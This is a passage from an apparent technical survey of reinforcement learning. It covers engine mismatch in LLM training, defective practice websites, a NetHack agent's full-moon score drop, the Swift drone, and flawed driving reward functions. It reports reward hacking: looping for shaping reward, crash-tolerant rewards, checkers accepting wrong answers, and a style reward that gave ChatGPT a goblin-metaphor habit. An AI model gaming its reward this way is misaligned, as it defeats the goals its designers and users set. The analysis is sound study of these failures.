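The claim that the mismatch is really an optimization problem is also too strong. In the VeXact experiments, training collapsed with vLLM but not with VeXact, so the optimizer alone didn't cause the collapse. It remains unclear why FP16 prevented the collapse for Qi and colleagues but not for Zhang and colleagues, and why per-token truncation did the reverse. The two groups used different models and problems. An obvious next experiment is to run VeXact with Zhang and colleagues' model, data and original learning rate. Their explanation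 would be much stronger if training still collapsed.

The researchers also disagree about whether the mismatch grows during training. Li and colleagues split it into the numerical difference between the engines at the same weights and policy lag, which arises when the inference engine uses older weights than the training engine. Over 40 training steps, the numerical part stayed about constant while the lag grew. *Beyond Precision* reports a growing mismatch in a set-up with no lag, but its measure adds up the differences over a whole answer, so longer answers can raise it even if the difference per token stays the same. Longer answers may not fully explain the growth, since the answers lengthened long before the collapse. Li and colleagues' 40 steps may also be too few to see the numerical part grow.

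The two parts need different corrections. One option is score centering, which subtracts the average of ∇log π under the inference engine. In the example with A and B, that average is 0.1, and subtracting it leaves 0. Li and colleagues trained a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles, once with an inference engine that used rounded 8-bit weights and once with one that kept its initial weights throughout. Without mismatch, the model reached 46.5% accuracy.

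| Correction | Accuracy with rounded weights | Accuracy with old weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centering alone was enough when the disagreement came from rounding, but not when it came from old weights. A developer who doesn't know which source dominates can easily choose the wrong correction.

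Making many updates from one batch of answers also widens the gap between the engines, because the weights move away from those that generated the answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared 16 updates per batch with one. Training remained stable with one update, but with 16 the gap grew substantially and validation performance fell.

### What exact agreement costs

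Engines that agree to the last bit are slower because they cannot use some of the fastest kernels. Their kernels must be batch-invariant, so that the result for one request does not depend on which other requests the engine is processing. Both vLLM and SGLang have a mode for this. Xin and colleagues found that these modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings.

The Detent system reduces the slowdown considerably. Many fast kernels are batch-invariant individually, but the results change because the engine selects a different kernel, or different settings, when the batch changes. Detent finds the few values through which the batch affects that selection and fixes them in advance. In training with Detent, writing the answers took 1.03 times as long per token as with the standard settings, and a complete step took up to 1.18 times as long. If the 25% estimate is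 right, this adds less time than recalculating every answer for an importance ratio.

Exact agreement is also easy to test. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a framework for training language models that has a mode in which both engines run matching kernels. The framework reports the difference between the engines' log-probabilities, which is exactly zero in supported configurations, so any other value is a failure. If the engines agree only approximately, someone has to decide how much disagreement is acceptable. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes recording that decision in a contract for each pair of kernels, with limits, an allowance for exceeding them, and three levels of severity. This approach keeps the fast kernels, but nobody yet knows which limits are safe for training.

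### Eight-bit inference

To speed up inference, developers are moving to even coarser number formats. FP8 formats use only 8 bits, and in the most precise one, E4M3, the next number after 1 is 1.125. Qiu and colleagues found that storing the weights in FP8 made inference 10–20% faster for an 8-billion-parameter dense model and 30–50% faster for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

The dense model was trained in BF16 and generated its answers in FP8. Accuracy suffered without a correction but matched ordinary BF16 training when the ratio was truncated per token. With the mixture-of-experts model, training with the same combination of precisions failed even with the correction. The mismatch grew for about 700 steps and then rose sharply, and accuracy dropped.

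When Qiu and colleagues used FP8 for training as well, the run stayed close to the BF16 baseline. Lowering the training engine's precision made training more stable because the two engines agreed better. This is hard to reconcile with the view that precision is the root cause, but it fits the Detent result, in which BF16 was harmless once both engines computed the same thing.

But FP8 training can also fail from causes outside the inference engine. Training has a forward pass, which calculates probabilities, and a backward pass, which calculates gradients. When Qiu and colleagues used E4M3 for both, training collapsed after about 500 steps. The size of the gradients jumped from about 0.3 to 1.75 and the mismatch surged, as in the other collapses. They examined the gradients layer by layer and found many too large for E4M3, which has a maximum of 448. In one type of expert layer, an average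 of 5% of the blocks of numbers had values outside that range, and the worst blocks lost up to half their data.

The fix was to use E5M2 for the backward pass, a format that is less precise but can represent values up to 57,344. The surge in mismatch was probably a symptom in this case, and someone who saw only that curve might have spent weeks trying to make the engines agree.

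## Faults in the environment: practice websites, NetHack and a racing drone

An agent is practising in a simulated online shop. Its task is "Buy a wireless mouse under $30 and place the order." The pages look normal, but the shop has four defects:

- The site has no working route to the cart.
- The mouse costs $24.99 in the product list and $34.99 on its own page.
- The "Add to cart" button changes the page but puts nothing in the cart's database record.
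- The task counts as complete when the order's status is "placed", and no button sets that status.

No policy can complete this task, but PPO still uses every failed attempt as evidence about the agent's choices. The example comes from *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which measured how such defects affect training.

### Building and checking the websites

Real websites are awkward for training agents because they change and are hard to reset. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a language model generate 500 practice sites for shopping, social media, banking, education, healthcare and government. Each site has 15 to 30 pages, a database and a set of tasks. Each task has a small program that checks the site's records to determine whether the agent succeeded.

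The sites had 12.4 defects each on average, and agents could complete only 48.6% of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues sort the defects into four kinds:

| Kind | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Structural | The link to the checkout leads nowhere |
| Semantic | A price reads "TBD" |
| Consistency | A product costs $49 in the list and $59 on its own page |
| Feasibility | The "Add to cart" button does not respond to clicks |

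An ordinary program checks the links and data types. Four copies of GPT-4, each with its own instructions, look for problems that take more judgement, such as implausible content. To decide whether a task is possible, a search program tries every available action from the starting page, then every action from each resulting state, and so on up to a fixed number of steps. If it finds a sequence that passes the task's success check, the task is feasible. The search is a good test oracle because anyone can replay the sequence it finds, but it may miss solutions longer than the limit.

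The system then repairs the defects, prioritizing those that are severe, affect many pages or cause other defects. It rechecks the affected part of the site after each repair. In the shop with the mouse, it adds the missing route to the cart, copies the database price of $24.99 to every page, and makes the two buttons update the right records. After repair, the sites averaged 3.3 defects each, and 94.8% of the tasks were feasible.

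The same kind of search guided the repairs and measured their success, so the result could have been too high. Zhang and colleagues checked it with a second, separately written search program, which gave 92.9%, and by replaying a sample of tasks themselves, which gave 91.7%.

Conventional checks of links and data types were much less useful on their own. They raised the share of feasible tasks only to 53.2%, and human testers' success rate fell from 36.9% to 27.2%.

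### Putting the defects back

Zhang and colleagues trained a small network with PPO on 350 of the sites and tested it on 75 others. After training on repaired sites, the network completed 58.7% of the test tasks. To find out which defects matter most, they put particular kinds of defect back into the repaired sites, trained again with the same settings, and measured how much the success rate dropped. This is mutation testing with the faults put in the environment instead of the training program.

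Semantic defects were the most common in the original sites, but many had only a modest effect. The largest drops came from missing submit buttons, forms the agent could not reach, and impossible completion conditions. An impossible completion condition is also a fault in the reward. Broken links did serious harm when they cut off a page the task required.

The paper shows these drops only in a chart, but a related experiment provides some numbers. Zhang and colleagues left out one checker at a time and trained on the resulting sites. The last column below is the loss in success divided by the number of extra defects.

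| Checker left out | Extra defects per site | Feasible tasks | PPO success | Points lost per extra defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 94.8% | 58.7% | – |
| Semantic | 3.4 | 80.4% | 44.9% | 4.1 |
| Consistency | 2.5 | 84.3% | 48.8% | 4.0 |
| Feasibility | 1.6 | 75.6% | 38.5% | 12.6 |

Leaving out the feasibility checker let through the fewest extra defects but did the most harm, about three times as much per defect as leaving out either of the other two.

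The loss of almost 14 points in the semantic row fits less well with the claim that common, visible defects do little damage. But the share of feasible tasks also fell in that run, so defects other than placeholder text must also have got through. A wrong price, for example, can make a task impossible if the task sets a price limit. The semantic checker also triggers the consistency checker to run again, so leaving it out weakens both.

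Developers often fix the bugs that people report most. On these websites, that would put "TBD" prices near the top of the list and a missing submit button near the bottom. It makes more sense to multiply how often a defect occurs by how much harm it does. Suppose placeholder text appears on 60 sites and costs 0.05 points of final success per site, while a missing submit button appears on 10 sites and costs 1 point per site. The placeholder text costs 3 points in total and the missing buttons cost 10. (These numbers are invented.)

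An impossible task does so much damage because the agent isn't fully rewarded for correct behaviour. In this set-up, it earns 1 point for completing a task and up to 0.5 for progress along the way, and loses 0.01 per step. If the submit button is missing, an agent that fills in the whole order form correctly still misses the 1 point for completion. The agent uses the same weights on every site, so training on this one makes careful form-filling look less valuable everywhere.

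A defect can also corrupt the reward while leaving the task possible. Zhang and colleagues normally check every change to a site's database before accepting it. Without this check, 93.9% of tasks were still feasible, but the share of database changes that broke the site's rules rose from 2.8% to 14.3%, and PPO's success rate fell to 48.1%.

### A NetHack agent at full moon

NetHack is a dungeon game that displays its world as text characters. In 2024, a trained NetHack agent began scoring about 40% lower than usual, although nothing in the code had changed. The cause was a full moon, because NetHack reads the date from the computer's clock and changes some of its rules with the phase of the moon.

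Most developers would suspect several other causes first. They could rule them out in this order:

1. **Chance.** NetHack scores vary widely, which is why *Katakomba* (2023) warns against comparing agents by their average score alone. If the standard deviation is as large as the average, the mean of 10 games has a standard error of about 32%, and a 40% drop proves little. With 1,000 games the standard error is about 3%, and bad luck is no longer a plausible explanation.
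2. **An edit to the code.** The developer restores the last version that scored well, along with the same weights. The score stays low.
3. **The libraries or the hardware.** The developer reinstalls the old libraries, then tries another computer. The score is still low, because the other computer's clock shows the same date.
4. **The environment.** The developer starts a game with an old seed and compares it with a recording from before the drop. A new message appears at the start: "You are lucky! Full moon tonight."

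The low score on the second computer is misleading, because it seems to confirm that something is wrong with the policy. Restoring old files doesn't help, since none of them contains the date, and fixing the seed has no effect on the clock.

The drop in score is odd because a full moon helps the player in one respect. According to NetHack Wiki's *Time*, it raises the character's base Luck by one. It also keeps werecreatures mostly in animal form and makes dogs harder to tame at night. These changes seem too small to cut a competent player's score by 40%. The policy more likely reacted badly to something unfamiliar, perhaps the message itself. A developer could test this by showing the message on an ordinary day and, separately, hiding it during a full moon.

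### What a pinned clock would have done

Setting NetHack's clock to the same date and time for every test would have kept the agent's score steady and made the search for a bug unnecessary. But the policy would still have played badly at full moon, and the tests would not have revealed it.

NetHack divides the lunar month into eight phases of three or four days each, so the full-moon rules apply about an eighth of the time. An agent that loses 40% of its score under those rules loses only about 5% averaged over the month, which is easy to miss. A pinned clock is therefore useful for checking whether an edit has broken something, but a test of the agent itself should cover several dates and times. NetHack Wiki lists enough effects to choose them:

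| Clock | What changes |
| --- | --- |
| Full moon | Base Luck rises by one, and werecreatures are usually in animal form |
| New moon | A cockatrice's hissing attack always starts turning a player without a lizard corpse to stone, instead of one time in ten |
| Friday the 13th | Base Luck falls by one |
| 22:00 to 05:59 | Gremlins can steal some of the player's powers |
| 00:00 to 00:59 | Undead monsters do twice as much damage |

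The time of day matters too, so an evaluation run overnight differs slightly from the same evaluation run in the afternoon. Moving the job to a server in another time zone can have the same effect.

*The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) introduced the standard interface for training agents on the game. It asks researchers to report details including the character, the game's options, the permitted actions, the number of training seeds, and the average score over 1,000 games with new seeds, but it does not ask for the date.

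The version of the game also belongs on such a list. LWN's *NetHack 5.0.0 released* (2026) reports more than 3,100 fixes and changes in that version, and saved games from earlier versions no longer work. An agent transferred to 5.0.0 would be playing a different game with the same weights. The interface also changes between versions. For version 1.0.0, NLE's *Releases* lists a patch to NetHack 3.6.7 and a move from Gym to Gymnasium that can break existing programs. Such a move can also change scores, as the different time limits in Gym and Gymnasium did in the comparison of PPO libraries.

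A second measure of performance can help interpret a drop in score. The NetHack score is only a rough guide to progress, since expert players can win the game while keeping their score low. *Katakomba* recommends also reporting the dungeon level on which the agent dies. If the score fell by 40% but the agent still got as deep, it might be killing fewer monsters on the way.

### A working game behind a poor interface

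NetHack's programmers intended its behaviour at full moon, but *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* describes a more serious problem in the interface between the game and the agent. Players use menus to pick up one item from a pile, take things out of a container or cast a spell. Many agents see an open menu only partly or not at all. An agent that misses an open menu may try to walk down a corridor, and its key presses then select menu items instead.

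The post proposes showing the agent the contents of the menu and letting it choose "option 1" or "option 2" instead of working out which letter to press. In one test, agents with the new interface learned to pick up only the gem named "pick me up" from a pile of two. In the full game, this and several similar changes together modestly improved PPO's performance.

Unlike the shop with no working checkout, NetHack is a game people can win. But a task that is possible for a person can be nearly impossible for an agent that sees less of the screen, so a feasibility check should use the agent's own observations and actions. The search program for the practice websites uses only the actions the site offers the agent, but it can compare hidden database states that the agent never sees.

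### Measuring the gap for a racing drone

A simulator can also work correctly and still differ from the physical world. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a system that learned to race a small four-rotor drone in a simulator and then beat human champions on a real track with seven square gates and a 75-metre lap. Drones in such races reach more than 100 km/h.

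Swift estimates its position and speed from an onboard camera and motion sensors. A neural network turns these estimates and the position of the next gate into commands for thrust and rotation. Kaufmann and colleagues trained this network with PPO, mainly rewarding progress towards the next gate. Training ran for 100 million simulated steps and took 50 minutes on one workstation.

The simulator already included the drone's motors, battery and aerodynamics, but it differed from reality in two important ways. The real drone did not accelerate exactly as the simulator predicted, and its position estimates drifted because the camera image blurs at high speed. Kaufmann and colleagues measured and corrected both errors as follows:

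1. They flew the first policy around the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in total. External motion-capture cameras supplied its exact position, so it could fly before anyone had solved the problem of drift.
2. During these flights, they also recorded what the drone's own sensors reported. The difference between the sensor estimates and the motion-capture data gave the error in perception.
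3. They compared the drone's real acceleration with the simulator's prediction for the same state and thrust. The difference gave the error in the physics.
4. They added models of both errors to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

The program corrects the simulator's physics using recorded flight data. In an invented example, the simulator predicts an acceleration of 12 m/s². The program finds the five most similar moments in the flight data, where the real values were lower than the simulator's predictions by 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. It subtracts the average, 1.4, and uses 10.6. A single correction works because the physics error was nearly the same each time the drone was in the same state.

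The perception error varied from flight to flight, so a single average would not have been enough. Kaufmann and colleagues modeled it with Gaussian processes, which describe a range of smooth curves that fit the data. Each curve is one way the position estimate might drift, and the policy had to learn to fly with many of them.

They then repeated the measurement with the improved policy and trained it once more. Lap times changed by only about 0.02 seconds, so one round of correction was apparently enough for this track. For comparison, Swift's best lap and the best human lap differed by 0.16 seconds.

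### Race results and comparisons

The three human champions had a week to practise on the track before racing Swift over three laps.

| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of 25 races, or 60%. With so few races, its true chance of winning could be anywhere from about 39% to 79%, so the result doesn't establish that it was better than the champions. It did set the fastest race time, by half a second. Its advantages included a reaction delay of 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, but its camera delivered only 30 images a second to their 120.

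Swift lost ten races, four after colliding with the other drone, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower. The flight data could correct the simulator's errors about Swift's movement and sensors, but the policy could not learn from it to avoid the other drone, because Swift has no information about its opponent.

Kaufmann and colleagues also compared Swift with three other methods in simulation. One was a policy trained only in a simplified simulator, one used domain randomization, and one calculated the fastest path in advance and tried to follow it. The table shows which methods could complete a lap:

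| | Exact position | Realistic errors in position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple physics | All four | Only Swift |
| Detailed aerodynamics | Only Swift | Only Swift |

The method with the precomputed path had the fastest lap under ideal conditions, but it failed as soon as either the physics or the position estimates became more realistic. Testing only under ideal conditions would therefore have led to choosing the wrong method.

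The comparison favours Swift, because the simulated position errors came from the same model that Kaufmann and colleagues had used to train Swift. They acknowledged this and ran another test in which all the methods had access to that model. The other three then completed more of the track, but only Swift finished reliably. The real races are still better evidence, because their conditions did not come from a model.

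### Domain randomization

Domain randomization means training a policy over many versions of a simulator. Before each episode, the program picks new values for uncertain properties, such as the drone's weight or the delay in its sensors. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest average return:

E[*G*(π, ξ)], with settings ξ drawn from a range that the designers choose

If the range includes conditions close to the real ones, the policy has a good chance of working there, even without any real flight data. But a policy that has to cope with every setting may be too cautious for any particular one.

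Take a drone that approaches a sharp turn at 20 m/s and has to stop before it. The distance it needs is *v*² / 2*a*, where *v* is its speed and *a* its braking power. The (invented) figures below compare a policy that learned from a measured value of 20 m/s² with one that trained over the range from 16 to 24 and learned to be safe across all of it:

| Real braking power | Distance needed | Measured value: brakes at 10 m | Randomized: brakes at 12.5 m |
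| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 m/s² | 10 m | Stops in time | Stops in time, but brakes 2.5 m early |
| 18 m/s² | 11.1 m | Crashes | Stops in time |
| 15 m/s² | 13.3 m | Crashes | Crashes |

The policy trained on the measured value wins the race as long as the measurement is accurate. If the battery is slightly weaker, the randomized policy does better, and if it is much weaker, both fail. Training on a wider range would protect against this, but the drone would brake early on every turn.

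Randomization also covers only the properties that someone thought to vary. Varying weight and battery would not prepare a policy for a position error that grows in every fast turn, though flight data would reveal that error. This may be why domain randomization did so badly in the comparison with Swift, but different properties and ranges might have done better.

The two methods can be combined. Swift learned from measurements of one drone on one track, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that it can fail if the lighting changes, because its vision system depends on the track looking as it did during training. They suggest training part of that system under more varied conditions. A developer could likewise measure the drone's braking power and then randomize it within a narrow range around that value.

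### Broken or just different

An environment is broken if it doesn't do what its own tasks or rules require. A search program can find that the practice shop has no working checkout without comparing it to a real shop. Such a test can't detect that an environment differs from the real world if it follows its own rules. The drone simulator's physics were consistent but slightly wrong, and someone had to fly a real drone to find that out.

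The website experiments contain both problems. Repairing the sites made the tasks possible, and the best policy completed 58.7% of tasks on practice sites it had not seen before. Zhang and colleagues then tested it on three existing benchmarks without further training:

| Benchmark | Trained on original sites | Repaired sites, reward only at the end | Repaired sites, reward for progress too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
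| WebArena (selected tasks) | 12.4% | 14.7% | 18.6% |
| WebShop | 29.6% | 37.2% | 43.8% |
| MiniWoB++ | 38.9% | 48.5% | 55.4% |

The repairs helped on all three, though the first gain on WebArena is small enough to be due to chance. Even the best policy failed at more than four fifths of the WebArena tasks. WebArena's websites differ from the practice sites and may be harder, so these failures don't mean that the practice sites are still broken.

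When a policy fails, it makes sense to check for a broken environment first. Zhang and colleagues check whether the task was possible, then whether the site updated its records correctly, then whether the reward reflected real progress, and only then attribute the failure to the policy. If the environment passes these checks but the policy fails in another environment, the developer has to compare the two. The failure may come from a mismatch between them, or the policy may have learned a goal that only happened to match the right one in training.

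Removing every defect can also make practice less realistic. Real websites have dead links and contradictory prices, and an agent trained only on possible tasks never practises recognising impossible ones. A practice site could deliberately include some impossible tasks, as long as the agent can report the problem and is rewarded for doing so.

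## Reward functions published for self-driving cars

Researchers who train driving policies usually write a formula that adds points for things like speed and progress and subtracts points for things like collisions. They do this because a program can't look up whether a car drove well, the way it can check a practice shop's database to see whether an order went through.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed the reward functions from 19 papers and found serious problems in most of them without training any policies. Thirteen were all the papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving that they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. The other six came from respected venues that focus more on autonomous driving. They arbitrarily picked ten of the 19 for closer study and wrote to the researchers behind them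 for missing details.

### Eight checks

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a style of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 used shaping, and arguably 2 more |
| Order of preference | The reward ranks a bad trip above a better one | 7 of 9 |
| Tolerance of risk | The reward accepts too many crashes | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | A trained policy exploits the reward | One mild case |
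| Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something that matters | No count |
| Redundant outcomes | The reward counts the same thing twice | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until the agent behaves | 8 of 8 who described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the task | 9 of 10 |

A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the others is only a warning. Two of the checks cover nine of the ten papers because a collision seemed impossible in the tenth paper's task.

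### Kilometres per crash

Suppose a reward function gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 100 points for each crash. A parked car scores 0, and a car that crashes once every 100 km also averages 0. A car that crashes once every 200 km scores higher than a parked one.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues used police-reported crashes in the United States. Their ratios imply that drivers aged 16 and 17, who crash more often per kilometre than any other age group, go roughly 75,000 km between crashes. The penalty in the example would have to be 75,000 points to set that standard. Knox and colleagues also applied Peck and colleagues' estimate that being drunk multiplies a driver's risk by 37, which gives about 2,000 km per crash for drunk drivers of that age.

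Published formulas are more complicated, because many also charge for time or pay for arriving. Knox and colleagues therefore compared the returns *G* of three trips: staying parked, driving successfully, and driving well until a crash halfway. The formula is indifferent when the probability *p* of a successful trip satisfies

*G*(parked) = *p* *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) *G*(crash)

A 2018 reward function by Isele and colleagues for crossing intersections takes away 0.01 points per step of 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, and gives 1 point for getting across. If crossing takes 4 seconds and the time limit is 20 seconds, the returns are:

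- success: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- parked: −100 × 0.01 = −1

This gives *p* = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835, or about five successful crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so one crash every 0.11 km is acceptable under this formula.

The strictest of the nine formulas, by Cai and colleagues, is for driving through crowds. It deducts about 2,300 points for a crash at the car's average speed, 120 for staying parked until the time limit, and 31 for a successful 40-metre trip. Driving therefore scores better than staying parked unless the car crashes more than once every 1.02 km, which is about 2,000 times the drunk teenager's crash rate.

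Seven of the nine formulas prefer a certain crash halfway to staying parked. In one of them, by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, driving at the ideal speed earns about 5 points every tenth of a second and a collision costs 10, so a collision costs as much as two tenths of a second of driving. (Another of the seven was for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues agree that real-world safety standards don't apply to it.)

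These numbers are rough. Police reports miss many minor collisions that a simulator would count, and Knox and colleagues had to guess some of the trip lengths. The result also depends on the time limit. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds at intersections with a blocked view, and with that limit the same calculation gives an acceptable rate of one crash for every two successful crossings. But these factors don't come close to explaining a 2,000-fold gap.

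Cars trained on these formulas don't necessarily crash constantly, because a crash also ends the episode and the car loses whatever it would have earned on the rest of the trip. With the formula by Chen and colleagues, a completed trip earns 1,225 points and a crash halfway leaves 601.5, so a policy that can drive safely scores higher by doing so. The problem is that a policy that can't drive safely also scores higher by driving than by not driving.

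Designers have a practical reason to keep the penalty for crashing low. An agent crashes often at the start of training, and if the penalty is heavy, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually to its proper level. To set that level, they propose measuring every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel were worth $1, the reward for 11.6 million km would offset the penalty for one death.

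### Paying for progress

Shaping rewards in the driving papers encouraged cars to stay in the middle of the lane, steer straight and keep away from other vehicles. These are usually good habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The mild loophole in the table came from a racing agent that always tried to stay in the centre of the track, even where another line would have been faster.

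Extra reward for progress can also pay an agent for going in circles, as it did for the boat in CoastRunners. Suppose a car is two steps from its destination, first at a point called "far" and then at one called "near". It gets 2 points whenever it moves closer, loses nothing for moving away, and gets 5 points for arriving. With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

- arriving: 2 + 0.9 × (2 + 5) = 8.3
- going back and forth between far and near: 2 + 0.9² × 2 + 0.9⁴ × 2 + … ≈ 10.5

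The best policy never arrives. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs of this kind to the form of the shaping reward. The safe form is potential-based shaping, which pays γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) at every step. Let Φ be 2 at "far", 4 at "near" and 0 once the trip is over:

| Behaviour | Shaping reward at each step | Discounted total | Total with 5 points for arriving |
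| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrive | 1.6, −4 | −2 | 2.5 |
| Go back and forth | 1.6, −2.2, 1.6, −2.2, … | −2 | −2 |
| Stay at "far" | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, … | −2 | −2 |

Shaping contributes −2 whatever the car does, so it can't change which policy is best. A single step can still earn a positive reward, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that some steps around a loop can too. But the agent can't raise its total by looping. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of shaping can change the best policy in some environments.

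The guarantee depends on the final potential being zero. Suppose the car crashes on reaching "near", the penalty for a crash is 3 points, and the designer has left the potential there at 4. The reward for crashing is then 0.9 × 4 − 2 − 3 = −1.4, which is higher than the −2 for staying put. With a final potential of 0, the reward for crashing is −5.

The reward function that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress, and a car that crashes keeps its points. Knox and colleagues estimate that crashing halfway through a 1 km trip earns 501 points, while staying parked earns 0. If the designers had treated the points for progress and speed as potential-based shaping, with a potential of zero at the end of the episode, crashing would have earned about 2 points less than staying parked. They would then have needed a separate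 reward for arriving.

If the final potential is set to zero and only the goal carries a reward, every episode that misses the goal gets the same shaped return, however close the agent came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately leaves the final potential above zero, giving up the guarantee to try to speed up learning. That can be a reasonable trade if the designer knows about it, but none of the eight closely studied driving papers that used shaping separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe.

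The rules for ending an episode can also mask a loophole in the reward function. The formula by Chen and colleagues gives no reward for arriving. A car that drove around for the full 50 seconds would score about 2,450 points, twice as much as one that reached its destination in 25 seconds. A rule that ends the episode when the car strays from its route prevents this. A reviewer therefore needs to know such rules, but only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, ending conditions and step length.

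### What a review on paper misses

These checks require little more than the formula, the rules of the task and some arithmetic, so a designer can do most of them before training. But they reveal problems only with trips that somebody thinks to compare. For example, Knox and colleagues considered rewarding a car for the fraction of the route it completes. A taxi that always stops halfway then scores the same on average as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Most passengers would prefer the second taxi, but comparing a crash, a parked car and a successful trip would not reveal this problem.

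Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) write in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers make sure a reward works in the situations they have in mind, but the agent later meets others. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) used a program to search for traffic scenes that would expose flaws in a driving reward. In one of these scenes, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. The search worked better than picking the scenes that looked hardest.

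Many designers would reply that they don't rely on the formula, because they train a policy, watch it drive, adjust the reward and try again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) justifies this approach on the grounds that a designer cares about what the agent learns to do, not the return it earns. On this view, a reward that scores crashing higher than parking is fine as long as the trained policy drives carefully.

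Tuning rewards by trial and error probably explains why Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes, since anyone watching would notice a car driving in circles. But watching a car for 100 km can't show whether it crashes every 10,000 km or every 100,000. The tuned reward may also work only under the conditions the designer tested. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, confirmed in experiments that designers can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm and its settings.

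Booth and colleagues also watched experts design rewards and found that they typically judged each action in each state separately, although the algorithm maximises the total reward over time. This may be why a collision penalty of 10 points seems reasonable. The penalty is twice the 5 points earned for one step of driving, but far less than the 600 earned for half a trip.

### Newer ways to test a reward

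Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the comparison of preferences into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of trips, or of policies that lead to several possible trips, and the reward function ranks the same pairs by expected return. Without ties, the score is

(pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs

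The score runs from −1 to 1. In the driving example, a successful trip earns 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds on 90% of trips and crashes on the rest averages 4 points, so the reward function ranks it above parking. If a person ranks parking higher, because one crash in ten trips is far too many, but agrees with the reward function on the other five pairs, the score is (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

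In a later experiment, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward function for LunarLander. All could see the returns their weights gave to 15 pairs of recorded landings, along with an expert's preferences, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The standard errors were 18 and 20 points, so the real benefit could be much smaller.

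The coefficient doesn't reflect how serious a disagreement is. If the list has enough easy pairs, a reward function could score close to 1 and still rate a crash above a parked car, so a designer should also read the pairs that produced disagreements.

Another option is to write a bad policy by hand and see how the reward scores it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* did this for HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned at least 75% of the available reward, and two of the researchers judged all nine unnatural. To check whether training was to blame, the team scripted one policy that hopped while facing backwards and another that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained ones, so the fault was in the reward.

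For language models, the reward is often a program that checks an answer or an action, and it can accept wrong ones or reject correct ones. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing these checkers before training, which means feeding them many generated inputs to find wrong answers they accept. Its tests found such errors in checkers for mathematics, code and calls to other programs. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) looked for the opposite error by running a model's existing rollouts through a rule-based reward for tasks such as banking and travel. Of 71 successful rollouts the reward had marked as breaking a rule, 26 had done nothing wrong.

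## Creature metaphors in ChatGPT and the reward behind them

Rewards for a chatbot's writing style depend on someone's taste, and training can turn a slight preference into a noticeable habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward for a nerdy style led ChatGPT to mention goblins and gremlins more and more often.

In November 2025, after the model GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the investigators to include both words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming, but it published no absolute rates, so outsiders cannot judge how common the words were. A 175% rise could mean an increase from 4 uses per million answers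 to 11, or from 4 per hundred to 11.

With GPT-5.4, the creatures became noticeably more common, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared.

### Two thirds of the goblins

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which worked through a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The other personalities together accounted for 97.5% of responses and 33.3% of mentions, so the ratio of mentions per response is

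(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78

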